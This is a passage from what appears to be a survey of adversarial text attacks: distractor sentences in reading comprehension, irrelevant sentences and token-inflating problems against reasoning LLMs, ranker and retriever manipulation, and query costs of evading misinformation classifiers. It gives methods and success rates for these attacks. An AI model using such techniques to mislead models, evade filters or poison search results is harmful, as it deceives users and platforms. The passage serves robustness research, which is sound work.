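AddSent then appends each surviving sentence to the paragraph in turn and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. This takes at most five queries and doesn't require the victim's probabilities. A variant, AddOneSent, appends one of the surviving sentences at random and sends no queries.

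AddAny adds a sequence of words that need not be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and goes through their positions in random order, trying 20 other common words and every word of the question in each position. It keeps the word that most lowers the victim model's expected score, so it needs the model's output probabilities. If three passes fail, it starts four more sequences and works on all five for another three passes. For a ten-word question, this allows up to 900 queries in the first stage and 4,500 in the second, regardless of the paragraph's length. AddCommon works the same way but leaves out the question's words.

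Jia and Liang measured the results by F1, which compares the words in the system's answer with those in the correct one. If the correct answer is "John Elway" and the system answers "Elway", every word it gave is right but it found only half of the words it should have, and F1 combines the 1 and the 0.5 into 0.67. These are the averages for the four systems that they used while developing the attacks:

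| Added text | Queries | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 75.7 |
| AddCommon (ten common words) | up to thousands | 46.1 |
| AddOneSent (a random distractor) | none | 43.4 |
| AddSent (the worst of up to five distractors) | up to 5 | 31.3 |
| AddAny (ten words, some from the question) | up to thousands | 6.7 |

They then tried the distractors on twelve more published systems. Across all sixteen, F1 averaged 75.4 without an attack, 46.6 with AddOneSent and 36.4 with AddSent. AddOneSent, which needs no access to the victim model, therefore caused nearly three quarters of the drop in F1 that AddSent did.

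The added sentences misled people much less than they misled the systems. Crowd workers' F1 fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with AddOneSent. It fell to 79.5 with AddSent, but AddSent picks the worst of up to five sets of human answers, some of which contain ordinary mistakes. When people got a question wrong only after AddSent changed the paragraph, their answer came from the added sentence 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the systems. Jia and Liang also read 100 of one system's failures and found only one where the added sentence could count as an answer, because AddSent had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

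The systems held up best when the paragraph repeated the question's wording. In 41.5% of the cases that one system got right despite the distractor, four consecutive words of the question also appeared in the paragraph, compared with 21.0% of the cases it got wrong. The systems also did better on short questions, because changing one word of a short question can make the distractor irrelevant, whereas a distractor made from a long question still shares most of the question's words. All the passages were single paragraphs, so the experiment can't show whether a distractor is less effective in a longer text.

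AddSent's distractors also worked on systems they were not chosen for, lowering F1 to between 32 and 40. AddAny's word sequences transferred less well. Those tuned to one system cut its F1 to 7.6 but left the other three between 54 and 61. AddSent's grammatical sentences apparently exploit a weakness that the systems share, while much of AddAny's extra damage comes from fitting the words to one system.

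### Training against distractors

Jia and Liang retrained one system on paragraphs with distractors, and its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then used different fake answers and moved the distractor from the end of the paragraph to the start. The retrained system scored 39.2, hardly better than the original system's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

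*Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) therefore proposes training on distractors placed at random positions, with a wider range of fake answers. It also adds input features that mark how words are related in meaning, because AddSent often relies on the model missing an antonym.

BERT did better on these tests. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) trained it with small gradient-based perturbations, and one version had the highest scores under both AddSent and AddOneSent. Most of that improvement came from higher accuracy on ordinary questions, not from learning to resist distractors. KAR, a different system that uses the word relations in WordNet directly, had the smallest drop in score between ordinary and attacked paragraphs.

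### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long series of steps before they answer. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would mislead such models when added to any mathematics problem. An attacker who has such a sentence can add it to a new problem without querying the model first or adapting the sentence.

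Finding added text that makes a model answer incorrectly takes many attempts, and reasoning models are slow and expensive to run. Rajeev and colleagues searched on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, then tested the successful additions on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. GPT-4o added words before or after a problem, V3 answered it, and another model checked the answer. If the answer was still correct, GPT-4o revised the addition, for up to 20 rounds.

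V3 solved 1,618 of 2,000 problems without any additions, and the search made it fail on 574 of these, or 35%. Of the 574 altered problems, 114 also misled R1. Rajeev and colleagues checked the problems by hand. Only 60% kept their original meaning, and R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of those. This leaves roughly 55 valid attacks on R1, or 3% of the 1,618 problems.

From these cases they took three sentences that did not depend on the problem: advice about saving money, a fact about how much cats sleep, and a question suggesting that the answer might be near a certain number. They tested these on 225 problems. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and the error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%.

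The tripling for R1 overstates the attack's effect, because it counts a problem as a failure if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. If R1 made random errors on 1.5% of its attempts, three independent attempts would include at least one error 4.4% of the time without any attack. Errors tend to cluster on hard problems, so chance alone would explain less than that. The results for single sentences are a fairer guide. Individually, the three sentences multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0, and on 225 problems a doubling means about seven errors instead of three. The paper's abstract says that the fact about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. But if the results list the sentences in the order in which the paper introduces them, that sentence did not change R1's error rate and multiplied the smaller model's by only 1.24.

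The suggested number was the most effective addition overall, but it is relevant to the problem and might well mislead a student too. In one geometry problem, R1 correctly answered 61 without the suggestion. When told that the answer might be around 175, it wrote 16,420 tokens instead of 2,346, ran into contradictions, and settled on 175 because the problem seemed to suggest that answer.

The effect on answer length was larger. This table gives the share of answers that grew beyond a given multiple of their original length:

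| Model | Over 1.5 times | Over 2 times | Over 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Smaller model trained on R1's outputs | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

Longer answers cost more to produce, so an attacker can do harm by lengthening them even when the final answer is correct. But answer length varies between runs on the same problem, and the table has no baseline for that variation, so some of the growth may be due to chance. Rajeev and colleagues also describe OverThink, an attack that hides an unrelated but laborious problem in the documents a model consults. The attack made models generate up to 46 times as many tokens.

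These models date from late 2024 and early 2025 and are no longer the strongest, but they were far harder to distract than the systems of 2017. Part of the difference comes from the distractors. A fact about cats is unrelated to an algebra problem, whereas AddSent copies most of the question and offers a plausible wrong answer.

### Emoji before and after the text

The added material can be emoji rather than words. *Emoti-Attack* (Zhang, 2025) trains a generator to add a series of emoji before and after a text, both matching the text's overall sentiment. With up to 30 candidates per text, the attack changed RoBERTa's answer on 96.1% of the texts in an emotion-recognition set, using 3.8 queries on average. RoBERTa is a model similar to BERT. The attack also changed GPT-4o's answer on 79.0% of the texts.

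Zhang reports a modification rate of zero, since every word stays the same. But emoji express emotion, and the task is to distinguish fine shades of emotion. A text with laughing emoji before and after it may express more amusement than the same text without them, so some of the changed labels could be correct.

### Moving a document up a ranking

In search, the attacker's goal is to have a document appear higher in the results. Website owners have long tried to do this by stuffing pages with popular search terms. Modern systems usually work in two stages. A fast retriever picks perhaps a hundred or a thousand candidates from the whole collection, and a slower neural ranker then reads each candidate together with the search phrase and puts them in order. Let Rank(q, d) be the position of document d for search phrase q, with 1 at the top. The attacker looks for a change P such that

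Rank(q, d ⊕ P) < Rank(q, d), with ‖P‖ ≤ ε and Sim(d ⊕ P, d) ≥ λ

where d ⊕ P is the changed document, ε limits the number of words changed, and λ is the lowest acceptable similarity. The attacker normally sees the order of the results but not the scores behind it. An order still carries more information than a single label, and attackers use it to train a surrogate model, on which they can plan the attack without sending more queries.

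Copying the search phrase to the start of a passage is a very crude attack, but it works well. In *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*, Chen, He and colleagues (2023) found that it moved 86.9% of passages ranked between 51st and 100th into the top ten, and 47.8% of passages from the very bottom of a list of about 1,000. The attack requires no surrogate model and no queries to the ranker, but a reader who sees a stray search phrase at the top of a passage will probably suspect something.

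### Connecting sentences

Chen and colleagues wanted to get the same effect with a sentence that fits the passage. Their attack, IDEM, has the language model BART fill a gap between the search phrase and the passage. Because BART generates text that connects the two, its sentences tend to mention both. IDEM collects up to 500 of these sentences, each no longer than 12 words.

It then tries every sentence in every position: before the passage, after it and between any two of its sentences. Each combination gets the score

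α × coherence + (1 − α) × relevance

after scaling both parts to run from 0 to 1. A surrogate ranker supplies the relevance. For coherence, IDEM uses BERT's ability to judge whether one piece of text plausibly follows another. If the new sentence is in the middle, IDEM checks the joins on both sides and averages them. Chen and colleagues set α to 0.5 for passages ranked 51st to 100th and to 0.1 for the bottom ones, which need more of a push.

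The number of combinations of sentence and position grows with the length of the document. With 500 candidate sentences, a four-sentence passage gives 2,500 combinations and a forty-sentence article gives 20,500. But the attack tests all of them on the surrogate, so the number of queries to the victim stays the same.

Chen and colleagues compared IDEM with three earlier attacks. PRADA replaces important words with synonyms, while Brittle-BERT and PAT add a short string of tokens at the start. They gave each attack three surrogates: one trained on the victim's rankings for 6,837 search phrases, one trained on its rankings for 200, and one trained on a different public dataset without any access to the victim. The table shows how many of the passages ranked 51st to 100th reached the top ten:

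| Attack | Change to the text | 6,837 searches | 200 searches | No searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | replaces up to 20 tokens | 3.5% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| PAT | adds up to 12 tokens | 30.6% | 8.5% | 2.7% |
| Brittle-BERT | adds up to 12 tokens | 81.3% | 33.2% | 43.4% |
| IDEM | adds a sentence of up to 12 words | 87.4% | 74.8% | 65.3% |

Synonym replacement rarely lifts a passage that far, presumably because swapping words for synonyms does not add search terms that the passage never mentions. IDEM depends less on the surrogate than the other attacks, because BART writes the sentences and the surrogate only selects among them. For passages at the bottom of the list, IDEM's success rate was 54.3% with the best surrogate and 29.1% with the one trained without access to the victim model.

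IDEM's best result is almost the same as copying the search phrase, so its advantage over copying is that the text looks more natural. A version with 100 candidate sentences altered 5,000 passages in 11.3 hours on one graphics card, whereas Brittle-BERT needed nearly 800 hours.

With the best surrogate, the 100-candidate version placed 84% of its sentences at the start, where neural rankers tend to give the most weight. This placement matters more for long documents, because a ranker may never process the end of one. Chen and colleagues tested only the ranking stage, using short passages, and they note that the attack fails if the retriever doesn't select the document.

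### Combining words, phrases and sentences

A fixed budget of changed words can go on one long edit or on many small ones. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, let a program learn the best mix by reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and reward. Their attack, RL-MARA, can change 25 words per document. It works in three stages:

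1. A network looks at how strongly each word affects the surrogate's ranking. It marks places in the document for a word edit, a phrase edit of two to five words, or a sentence edit of six to ten words.
2. An existing attack proposes an edit for each place. PRADA supplies synonyms, PLAT supplies rewritten phrases, and PAT supplies a short sentence to put in place of the old text.
3. Another network applies the edits one at a time until the budget runs out.

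An edit that lowers the document's relevance earns a reward of −1. Any other edit earns

(rise in relevance ÷ number of words changed) + 0.2 × naturalness

where naturalness is the sum of two ratings by ChatGPT, one for fluency and one for similarity to the original document. Dividing by the number of words prevents long edits from winning just because they are long.

Liu and colleagues used web documents, cut to their first 512 tokens, and attacked three rankers. The most resistant was RankLLM, which had learned to imitate ChatGPT's rankings. These are the shares of documents from the bottom of its list of 100 that reached the top ten:

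| Attack | Reached the top ten |
|---|---|
| PRADA (words) | 6.7% |
| PAT (sentence) | 14.9% |
| Inserting random words from the search phrase | 19.7% |
| IDEM (sentence) | 21.8% |
| RL-MARA, one size of edit per document | 21.2% |
| RL-MARA, all three sizes in every document | 27.0% |
| RL-MARA, highest-scoring places first | 28.9% |
| RL-MARA, full version | 34.3% |

Most of the gain comes from mixing edits of different sizes, and learning the order adds about five points more. The result still needs independent confirmation. Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues write in *Led to Mislead* that the code for RL-MARA is not public and that the paper has too little detail for them to reproduce it. RL-MARA also replaces some of the author's words, so it loses the main advantage of adding text.

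### Appending a whole document

*SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) attacks the retriever, the stage that IDEM leaves out. A dense retriever converts each document into a single vector in advance and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the search phrase's. Changing a few words may barely move the vector of a document on an unrelated topic, so SentAttack adds an entire related document.

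The attacker in this setting sees only the top ten results. SentAttack gets around this by submitting each of those ten documents as a new search, which yields up to 100 documents for 11 queries. It uses these to train a surrogate retriever. It then collects documents related to the search phrase in the same way, groups them by topic, and picks one representative from each of five groups. After appending a representative to the target document, it replaces words in the combined text with synonyms to minimise

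0.4 × ‖v − c‖² + 0.6 × (1 − cos(v, q))

Here v is the vector of the combined text, c is the vector of the representative document, and q is the vector of the search phrase. SentAttack keeps the three best versions at each step rather than using a purely greedy search, so a bad early replacement need not spoil the result.

The table shows how often documents entered the top ten, by their original rank. MCARA, the strongest earlier attack in the comparison, also changes words to bring a document's vector closer to the vectors of higher-ranked documents.

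| Attack | Rank 101–200 | Rank 201–1,000 | Below 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting random words from the search phrase | 37.8% | 27.2% | 15.1% |
| MCARA | 43.5% | 28.1% | 24.4% |
| SentAttack, appending only | 27.4% | 15.8% | 4.5% |
| SentAttack, synonyms only | 47.2% | 32.8% | 15.6% |
| SentAttack, both | 55.4% | 51.9% | 34.9% |

For the lowest-ranked documents, the full attack had a higher success rate than the sum of the rates for its two parts, appending a related document and substituting synonyms. The appended document brings the text close enough to the search phrase for the synonyms to make the attack succeed.

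It is less clear that the retriever has made a mistake, because if the appended document answers the search, the combined text does too, with some unrelated material in front. Wei and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter to an attacker, who may only want an advertisement or a false claim to appear in the results. They also say that the change doesn't have to be hard to notice. Many retrievers now supply documents to a language model that writes the answer, so a human may never read them.

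A document that gets past the retriever must still rank well. Wei and colleagues passed the successful documents to a neural ranker, which seems to have demoted most of them, though the researchers conclude that the attack remains effective at this stage. In a final list of 100, documents from the easiest group had an average rank of 63.5, and only 40.1% were in the upper half, compared with the 50% expected from a random order. Those from the hardest group had an average rank of 89.7, and 4.9% reached the top ten.

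### Whether readers and filters notice

The usual objection to these attacks is that the added text can look out of place. AddAny's output is gibberish, and so are many of the token strings that Brittle-BERT puts at the start of a passage. Bigdeli and colleagues note that attentive readers and automatic filters can spot such strings. Their own attack, CRAFT, uses a large language model to write the inserted sentences. They train the model on examples of sentences that did or did not raise a document's rank, then train it further to prefer the ones that raised it most.

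Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both asked people to say whether a document had been tampered with. They used 32 documents per attack, with two annotators in the earlier study and five in the later one. The table gives the share of judgements that a document was normal:

| Documents | Chen and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 69% | 90% |
| Search phrase copied to the start | 36% | not tested |
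| Random words from the search phrase | not tested | 6% |
| PRADA | 45% | 53% |
| Brittle-BERT | 50% | not tested |
| PAT | 55% | 58% |
| IDEM | 64% to 78% | 79% |
| RL-MARA | not tested | 87% |

Both studies found that IDEM's sentences are harder to notice than strings of tokens or synonym swaps, even though synonym swaps add no text. The earlier test was too noisy to support finer distinctions. Its annotators suspected 31% of the unaltered documents and judged half of Brittle-BERT's to be normal. They judged documents from one version of IDEM to be normal more often than the originals, by about six judgements out of 64. SentAttack has no human test. GPT-4o-mini rated the fluency of its texts at 3.77 out of 5, close to MCARA's 3.81.

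Automatic measures of fluency can miss sentences that make no sense. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the ranker had placed a passage about carrying a baby in a sling 88th for a search about the right age for carrying a baby on one's back. After IDEM inserted "A child of any age can wear shoes with a sling", the passage rose to ninth, and its perplexity fell from 33.9 to 33.7, indicating slightly better fluency. Another version, with a sentence claiming that most parents wear infant carriers around ages 3, 4 and 5, ranked first. Both versions keep the original advice but add a false or meaningless statement next to it. AddSent's crowd workers would have removed a distractor that conflicted with the correct answer, whereas IDEM does not check whether its sentences are true.

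A spam filter can detect altered documents that fluency measures miss. Liu and colleagues ran one that looks for suspicious use of search terms. At its most lenient setting, it flagged 17.2% of IDEM's documents, 13.4% of PRADA's, 9.3% of PAT's and 6.2% of RL-MARA's. At the strictest setting, it flagged 72.9% of IDEM's and 40.3% of RL-MARA's. Without a figure for unaltered documents, it is unclear how many false alarms that setting would cause. IDEM does worse here than on the human tests because nothing stops BART from repeating the search terms, which also raise the document's ranking.

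## How the number of queries grows with the length of the text

A word-level attack tests the words one at a time, so it needs more queries as the text grows, unlike an attack that adds one sentence. Hossam, Le and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explain2Attack* that a large number of queries may arouse suspicion in practice.

### Counting the possible texts

Ranking by deletion takes one query for each word, plus one for the original text. The attack then tries replacements. If Cᵢ is the candidate set of word i, which includes the word itself, there are |Cᵢ| − 1 new texts to try at that position. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, give the total for a greedy search that visits each of W words once. It covers at most

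|C₁| + |C₂| + … + |C_W| − W + 1

texts, where the 1 stands for the original. If the attacker could combine replacements freely, the number of texts would be the product

|C₁| × |C₂| × … × |C_W|

With ten candidates per word, the greedy path contains 181 texts for a 20-word sentence and 1,801 for a 200-word review. With the deletions included, the greedy attack needs at most 201 queries for the sentence and 2,001 for the review, so its worst case grows in proportion to the length. The full space contains 10²⁰ texts for the sentence and 10²⁰⁰ for the review, far too many to search in either case.

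Limiting the number of edits doesn't help an exhaustive search much. There are 15,390 ways to change exactly two words of the sentence and 1.6 million ways to change two words of the review. For three words, the numbers are 831,060 and 957 million.

A greedy search can miss two replacements that work only together. If each replacement had the same effect regardless of the others, the best choice for each word alone would also be the best in combination, and greedy search would miss nothing. In real victim models, the effects seem to be independent enough for greedy search to do well, as the following comparison shows.

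### Searches that look beyond the greedy path

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared several search methods with the same replacements and constraints, since looser constraints alone can raise an attack's success rate.

**Full greedy search** skips the ranking. In each round, it tries every replacement for every word it has not yet changed and keeps the best resulting text. For a text of W words with T replacements per word, a round takes up to W × T queries. If the number of rounds also grows with the length of the text, the total number of queries grows with the square of the length.

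**Beam search** keeps the best b texts after each round instead of one, and tries every further replacement on each of them. An edit that looks second-best at first can therefore still end up in the final text. After the first round, beam search needs up to b times as many queries as full greedy search.

In an invented example, each word has nine possible replacements, the sentence needs two changes, and the review needs eight. The example also assumes that every word the ranked search visits is worth changing.

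| Search | 20 words, 2 changes | 200 words, 8 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with ranking by deletion | 39 | 273 |
| Full greedy | 352 | 14,149 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | up to 1,549 | up to 100,585 |

**A genetic algorithm** starts with a population of altered texts, 60 in these experiments. In each round it picks pairs of texts, favouring those that lower the victim's score most, and mixes their words to produce new ones. It then picks a random word in each new text and applies the best replacement for it. The search stops after 20 rounds if it has not succeeded. It makes at most about 60 × 20 × T queries, where T is the number of replacements per word, or 10,800 when T is nine. This limit does not depend on the length of the text, but longer texts still tend to take more queries because they need more changes and so more rounds.

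**Particle swarm optimisation** also uses 60 texts and up to 20 rounds. In each round it tries every replacement for every word in each text and samples one of the results. It then mixes each text with the best version of that text so far and with the best text the swarm has found. Because it tries every word, its maximum number of queries is W times that of the genetic algorithm, or about 2.2 million for the 200-word review.

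Yoo and colleagues ran all of these against BERT. The table shows their results with synonyms from WordNet. The query counts are averages over successful attacks. The average Yelp review is about 7.6 times as long as the average MR sentence.

| Search | MR: success | MR: queries | Yelp: success | Yelp: queries | Growth in queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 53.4% | 24 | 53.9% | 118 | 5 times |
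| Ranking by deletion | 54.0% | 40 | 54.3% | 238 | 6 times |
| Full greedy | 59.4% | 69 | 63.2% | 1,480 | 21 times |
| Beam search, b = 8 | 65.8% | 303 | 67.3% | 9,674 | 32 times |
| Genetic algorithm | 65.6% | 1,063 | 62.1% | 8,257 | 8 times |
| Particle swarm | 65.4% | 2,078 | 74.9% | 28,971 | 14 times |

On single sentences, beam search raises the success rate by about 12 percentage points with a few hundred extra queries. On Yelp it raises the rate by 13 points, but takes 41 times as many queries as ranking by deletion. Yoo and colleagues therefore recommend beam search for a sentence or two and ranking for anything longer than a few sentences, unless the number of queries doesn't matter. Beam search also makes fewer edits. On Yelp reviews that every search method attacked successfully, it changed 4.5% of the words, compared with 9.4% for ranking by deletion.

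The source of the replacements mattered more than the search method. With replacements from HowNet, a database that describes words by their basic units of meaning, ranking by deletion succeeded on 91.9% of Yelp reviews with 364 queries, while beam search succeeded on 95.6% but needed 19,810 queries. Ranking was worth the extra queries with HowNet, where random order succeeded on only 72.3% of the reviews. With WordNet, random order did almost as well as ranking.

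For very short texts, ranking can use more queries than it saves. On the logical inference sentences of SNLI, with replacements from word vectors, full greedy search took 7 queries and ranking by deletion took 22. The constraints probably left so few valid replacements that trying all of them took fewer queries than deleting each word in turn.

A search with a fixed number of texts and rounds also risks trying too few of the possible changes to a long text. The genetic algorithm matched beam search on MR but did worse than full greedy search on Yelp. *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization* (Mathai, Khare and colleagues, 2020) used a population of 64 and up to 60 rounds, and favoured texts that changed the victim model's score while staying close to the original in wording and meaning. The attack succeeded on 66% of short film-review sentences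 but only 36% of full IMDB reviews. The limited search may not fully explain this drop, because DeepWordBug, which uses no population, also did much worse on the longer reviews in the same comparison.

### What BODEGA measured

For the BODEGA benchmark, Przybyła and colleagues ran eight attacks against four victim models on the four misinformation tasks, using about 400 texts per task. The victims were a recurrent network with about a million parameters, BERT, and the 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Google's language model Gemma. They ran each combination twice, once on all the texts and once on only the non-credible texts that the victim had correctly flagged, for a total of 256 experiments.

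The tasks differ in more than length. The propaganda sentences come from 371 newspaper articles in which annotators marked 14 propaganda techniques. The label of a hyperpartisan article depends on the outlet that published it, so the victim model has to recognise a style. The rumour threads used for testing are all about the 2015 attack on *Charlie Hebdo*, and the training threads are about other events.

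BODEGA sets no limit on queries but records the average number each attack uses per text, including texts where the attack fails. The table gives these numbers averaged over the four victim models, with the share of texts whose label changed in brackets. In this setting, any change of label counts as a success, even if the victim had misclassified the original text.

| Attack | Propaganda (24 words) | Fact-checking (41 words) | Rumours (320 words) | News (709 words) |
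|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 27 (26%) | 54 (31%) | 236 (19%) | 391 (33%) |
| TextFooler | 62 (72%) | 110 (70%) | 654 (46%) | 793 (77%) |
| BERT-Attack | 76 (72%) | 153 (83%) | 860 (62%) | 910 (90%) |
| PWWS | 132 (74%) | 226 (69%) | 1,107 (46%) | 2,052 (79%) |
| Genetic algorithm | 887 (84%) | 846 (77%) | 2,605 (53%) | 1,741 (81%) |

The average news article is about 30 times as long as the average propaganda sentence, but BERT-Attack needed only 12 times as many queries for the articles. The genetic algorithm needed twice as many, mainly because it already used many queries on sentences.

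Factors other than length also affect the number of queries. Rumour threads are less than half as long as news articles, but BERT-Attack needed almost as many queries for the threads as for the articles, and the genetic algorithm needed more. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that each post in a thread contains its own clue to the label, so the attacker has to change many of them. Attacks on the threads also failed more often, and a failed attack usually tries more words than a successful one.

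The number of queries also depends on the victim model. On news articles, BERT-Attack averaged 488 queries against the recurrent network, 648 against BERT, 943 against the smaller Gemma and 1,561 against the larger one. The direction of the label change can affect the number as much. Against BERT, the same attack averaged 774 queries over all rumour threads, but only 366 when it had to make correctly flagged rumours pass as ordinary threads.

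*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent beam search that ranks the words first and then works down the list. At each word, it keeps the k best texts so far and tries b options on each, including deleting the word or leaving it unchanged. This takes at most k × b queries per word, so the number of queries doesn't grow quadratically as it does in an ordinary beam search. Even with k and b both set to 10, the lowest values considered in the paper, each word can take 100 queries.

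BeamAttack changed the label of practically every news article. Against BERT, it changed the label of 80% of the rumour threads, compared with 44% for BERT-Attack. On the rumour threads, BeamAttack needed roughly twice as many queries as the genetic algorithm, which averaged 4,425 against BERT, so it probably used nearly 9,000 queries per thread.

Fazla and colleagues also tried ranking words with LIME, a method that sends the victim model many randomly altered versions of a text and fits a simple linear model to the scores. They used 500 versions per text, whatever its length, so LIME needs fewer queries than deleting each word in turn only when the text has more than about 500 words. They warn that 500 versions may be too few for longer texts.

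### How much of a long article the victim reads

The news figures in BODEGA make long texts look cheaper to attack than they are, because the victims read only the first 512 tokens of an article, or roughly 400 English words. (The paper gives BERT's limit as 512 "characters", which appears to be a slip for tokens.)

The attacks apparently worked on shortened articles too. DeepWordBug spends nearly all its queries on ranking, one per word, so its query count is roughly the number of words it ranked. On propaganda sentences it used 27 queries for an average of 24 words, presumably because punctuation marks count as separate items. On news articles it used only 391 queries for an average of 709 words. This average ranged from 386 to 396 across the victims whose results the paper lists separately, as one would expect if the count depended on the text and not on how hard the victim was to fool.

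If DeepWordBug's query counts measure the amount of text that was open to attack, that text was 14 times as long for news articles as for propaganda sentences, not 30 times. BERT-Attack needed 12 times as many queries for news articles, and TextFooler needed 13 times as many. On this assumption, most of the apparent saving in queries on news articles disappears, and the number of queries grows almost in proportion to the length of the text that the victim model processes.

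The limit also affects TextFooler's original results on fake-news articles. The articles average 885 words, of which BERT can read fewer than half. Deleting a word that BERT never reads doesn't change its score, so several hundred of TextFooler's 4,403 queries per article probably gave it no useful information. The modification rate also understates how much of the text BERT reads was changed. TextFooler keeps a replacement only if it lowers BERT's score or changes its answer, so its edits must fall within the part that BERT reads. The 104 changed words are 11.7% of the average article but about a quarter of that part.

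By truncating long texts, these victim models therefore limit the number of queries an attack needs. But many current models can read a whole article, and for them, ranking every word of a 709-word article would take at least 709 queries.

### Why the cost often rises more slowly than the length

TextFooler's results on shorter texts give a cleaner comparison, because the average text in the first four sets below fits within BERT's limit. The last column shows the number of queries per changed word, a measure from Hossam and colleagues. Its values are ratios of the averages that Jin and colleagues report for attacks on BERT.

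| Test set | Words | Queries | Queries per word | Words changed | Queries per changed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 166 | 8.3 | 3 | 50 |
| AG News | 43 | 357 | 8.3 | 9 | 38 |
| Yelp | 152 | 827 | 5.4 | 21 | 39 |
| IMDB | 215 | 1,134 | 5.3 | 13 | 86 |
| Fake news | 885 | 4,403 | 5.0 | 104 | 43 |

IMDB texts are nearly 11 times as long as MR texts, and attacking them takes 7 times as many queries. Guo and colleagues report fewer queries for the same attack (110, 255, 406 and 733 on the first four datasets), but their counts also increase by a factor of about 7.

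The reason lies in how the attack spends its queries. If it tries replacements for k words, with an average of c replacements each, the total is about

1 + W + k × c

Dividing by the length gives roughly 1 + (k/W) × c queries per word. This number falls when the attacker has to try replacements for a smaller share of the words. This happened from MR to Yelp and IMDB, where the number of changed words rose more slowly than the length.

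Changing a smaller share of the words can be enough in a longer text because the attacker has more words to choose from. The 13 most influential words in a 215-word review are likely to matter more than 13 words picked at random. But if the evidence is spread evenly, as it may be in a rumour thread, the number of changes needed grows with the text, and the share does not shrink.

The number of queries per word also falls unevenly as texts get longer. It drops from AG News to Yelp but then stays close to five, even for articles almost six times as long as the Yelp reviews. IMDB reviews need few changes, but each change takes many queries. Ranking explains part of this, since it adds about 16 queries per changed word on IMDB and only 6 on MR. TextFooler may also have tried many words in the IMDB reviews for which no replacement helped.

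### Which query budgets are enough

Guo and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on each test set with three fixed limits on the number of queries. The table also shows how many queries the attack makes for an average text before it tries any replacement, when it queries BERT with the original text and with versions that each have one word deleted.

| Test set | Ranking alone | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
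|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 21 | 14% at 50 | 52% at 100 | 73% at 150 |
| AG News | 44 | 16% at 100 | 36% at 200 | 56% at 300 |
| Yelp | 153 | 32% at 200 | 63% at 400 | 80% at 600 |
| IMDB | 216 | 40% at 400 | 66% at 700 | 75% at 1,000 |

If we interpolate between these points, TextFooler succeeds on half of the texts with about 100 queries on MR, 270 on AG News, 320 on Yelp and 510 on IMDB. On news articles in the form that BODEGA's victim models processed them, BERT-Attack changed 90% of the labels with an average of 910 queries.

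Attacks on longer texts take more queries, but word-level attacks can still work on texts longer than a sentence unless the query limit is very small. With a limit of 50, ranking the words in a 49-word text uses every query. This is why Przybyła and colleagues also tested a version of BERT-Attack that orders the words at random when they set a 50-query limit. An attacker can often succeed on a paragraph with a few hundred queries, and on a full review or the first 400 words of an article with about a thousand. More thorough searches can take several thousand queries or more.

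These query budgets matter most to an outsider attacking a live system. At 10 to 100 posts a day, 910 queries from a single account would take between 9 and 91 days, and a news story may be out of date by then. A platform testing its own filter doesn't have this limit. Neither does an attacker who practises on a surrogate model, though an attack that works on the surrogate may fail on the victim.

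Attackers can also try to avoid the ranking queries. Hossam and colleagues train a separate network on similar texts, such as restaurant reviews when the target classifies film reviews, to pick out the words that reveal a text's label. The attack then ranks words by this network's scores instead of deleting each word and querying the target. They report success rates that match or exceed TextFooler's, with fewer queries. But skipping the ranking can save only about one query per word. For TextFooler on IMDB, that is about a fifth of the total, because most of its queries test synonyms. BERT-Attack would save a larger share on BODEGA's news articles, where ranking seems to account for roughly two fifths of its queries.

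An attacker can also reduce the number of queries per text by learning from earlier attacks on the same victim. Przybyła and colleagues describe XARELLO, an attack that uses reinforcement learning to learn which changes tend to work and then needs far fewer queries for each new text. The initial learning still takes many queries, and the attacker may have to repeat it whenever the platform updates its classifier.

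## Attacks that see only the model's final answer

TextFooler, BERT-Attack and most competing attacks rank words by their effect on the victim model's probabilities, which a label-only attacker can't see. When there are two labels, each query shows only whether the label has changed, and small edits to the original text almost never change it.

In *LimeAttack*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) consider the label-only setting the realistic case, as do Guo and colleagues, though neither paper surveys commercial interfaces. The setting does match how people classify text with a chat model. Zhu and colleagues' own prompt asks for one word, "positive" or "negative", and the attacker sees only that reply.

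Missing scores can be expensive. When Zhu and colleagues removed the limit on queries, their label-only attack succeeded on 47.6% of MR sentences against BERT, with an average of 821 queries. TextFooler, which saw the scores, succeeded on 46.5% with 51. Against a convolutional network the gap was smaller, 269 queries to 52. (Some of the difference comes from the search, because the label-only attack keeps several texts at a time.)

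### Starting from a text that already fools the victim

Most label-only attacks get around the problem by working backwards. Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *SSPAttack*, describe a simple version:

1. Replace nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the victim's answer changes.
2. Put the original words back one at a time, as long as the answer stays wrong.
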